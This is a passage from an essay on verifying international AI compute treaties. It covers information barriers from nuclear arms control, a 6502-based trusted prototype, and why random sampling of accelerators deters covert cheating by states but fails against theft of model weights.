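Arms-control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal its secret design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with what a real warhead should produce, and shows only a red or green light. The host state worries that the device may store or transmit the secret data, while the inspector worries that it may show green for a fake.

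One solution is for the parties to build several identical devices. The inspector randomly picks one to use and others to take home and dismantle, so the host never has to let the used device leave the country with secret data inside. A state that sabotaged only some copies would risk exposure, and both sides can study the design beforehand. States have tried out information barriers in joint exercises, but not in inspections under a treaty in force. The exercises show that rivals can build such equipment together, but not that it would survive a determined attempt to cheat.

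Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser reduced the risk of a hardware trojan by building a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II and other early home computers (*Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Nobody designing or making the chip in 1975 could have known that inspectors would want it decades later, so nobody had reason to plant a trojan to deceive them. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an optical microscope, and enthusiasts have already mapped its circuits.

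An old design does not by itself make a chip trustworthy, because a state could manufacture a new chip with a trojan and print an old date on it. Inspectors would have to buy old stock from many sources and examine samples. They would also need to check the memory and the converter that turns the detector's signal into numbers.

An AI accelerator can't use this trick because the old chips are far too slow. A 6502 at its original speed executes at most about 500,000 instructions a second, while an H100 performs nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Matching one H100 would take about four billion 6502s, even if each of their instructions did as much useful work as one H100 operation. Any accelerator fast enough for current models is recent enough for its maker to have known that intelligence services would be interested in it.

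A 6502 is too slow to monitor an accelerator's traffic. If it read one byte with every instruction, it would see about one in every 1.8 million bytes that an H100 can exchange over NVLink. But it could do the smaller, equally important job of comparing the findings of two modern guarantee processors, one from each bloc. Each processor could reduce its findings to a 32-byte hash, and the 6502 could compare the hashes in about a millisecond. As the vote counter, it would have to be more trustworthy than the processors it compares. A recent chip made in an old, coarse process could do this faster, but its maker would know what it was for, so inspectors would have to rely more on examining it.

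### When "secure enough" is enough

A treaty device is secure enough if defeating it is harder than cheating another way. Aarne and Petrie argue that even imperfect oversight of production would probably make the factory a poor place to attack. A government might find it easier to build a secret data centre with unregistered chips, so beyond some point, searching for hidden data centres would do more to enforce the treaty than adding another check on the guarantee processor.

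The argument is strong against a covert adversary that needs many altered devices. Suppose cheating brings a gain G if nobody detects it and a loss L if somebody does, and the chance of detection is p. Cheating does not pay on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

Aarne and Petrie suggest detailed tests on a random sample of 1 in 1,000 finished devices. The table uses the sampling formula from the discussion of inspection and assumes that the tests detect every altered device in the sample.

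| Altered devices | Chance that at least one is tested | Loss needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.995% | About 0.00005 times the gain |
| 1,000 | 63% | About 0.6 times the gain |
| 1 | 0.1% | 999 times the gain |

A state that wants to train a forbidden model needs thousands of accelerators, so the sample would probably expose it, and even a mild response from other states could make the attempt unattractive. The other checks add to the risk of detection. This reasoning hardly applies to an overt adversary, which has already accepted the loss, or to a government that thinks the gain would be decisive.

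The argument fails for theft, because one compromised device may be enough. The sample would miss that device 99.9% of the time, and no plausible punishment is 999 times as large as the value of a leading AI model to a state that wants it. A successful thief also no longer needs the monitored machines, because it can run the copy, or train it further, on far fewer unregistered chips.

States would therefore need a different standard for confidentiality. They could keep weights away from any device that a rival had helped to make, except inside a building that almost no information can leave. Even a checking device that released only one bit a day could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than nine months. The owner would therefore have to change the keys more often than that and keep encrypted copies of the weights out of the rival's reach.
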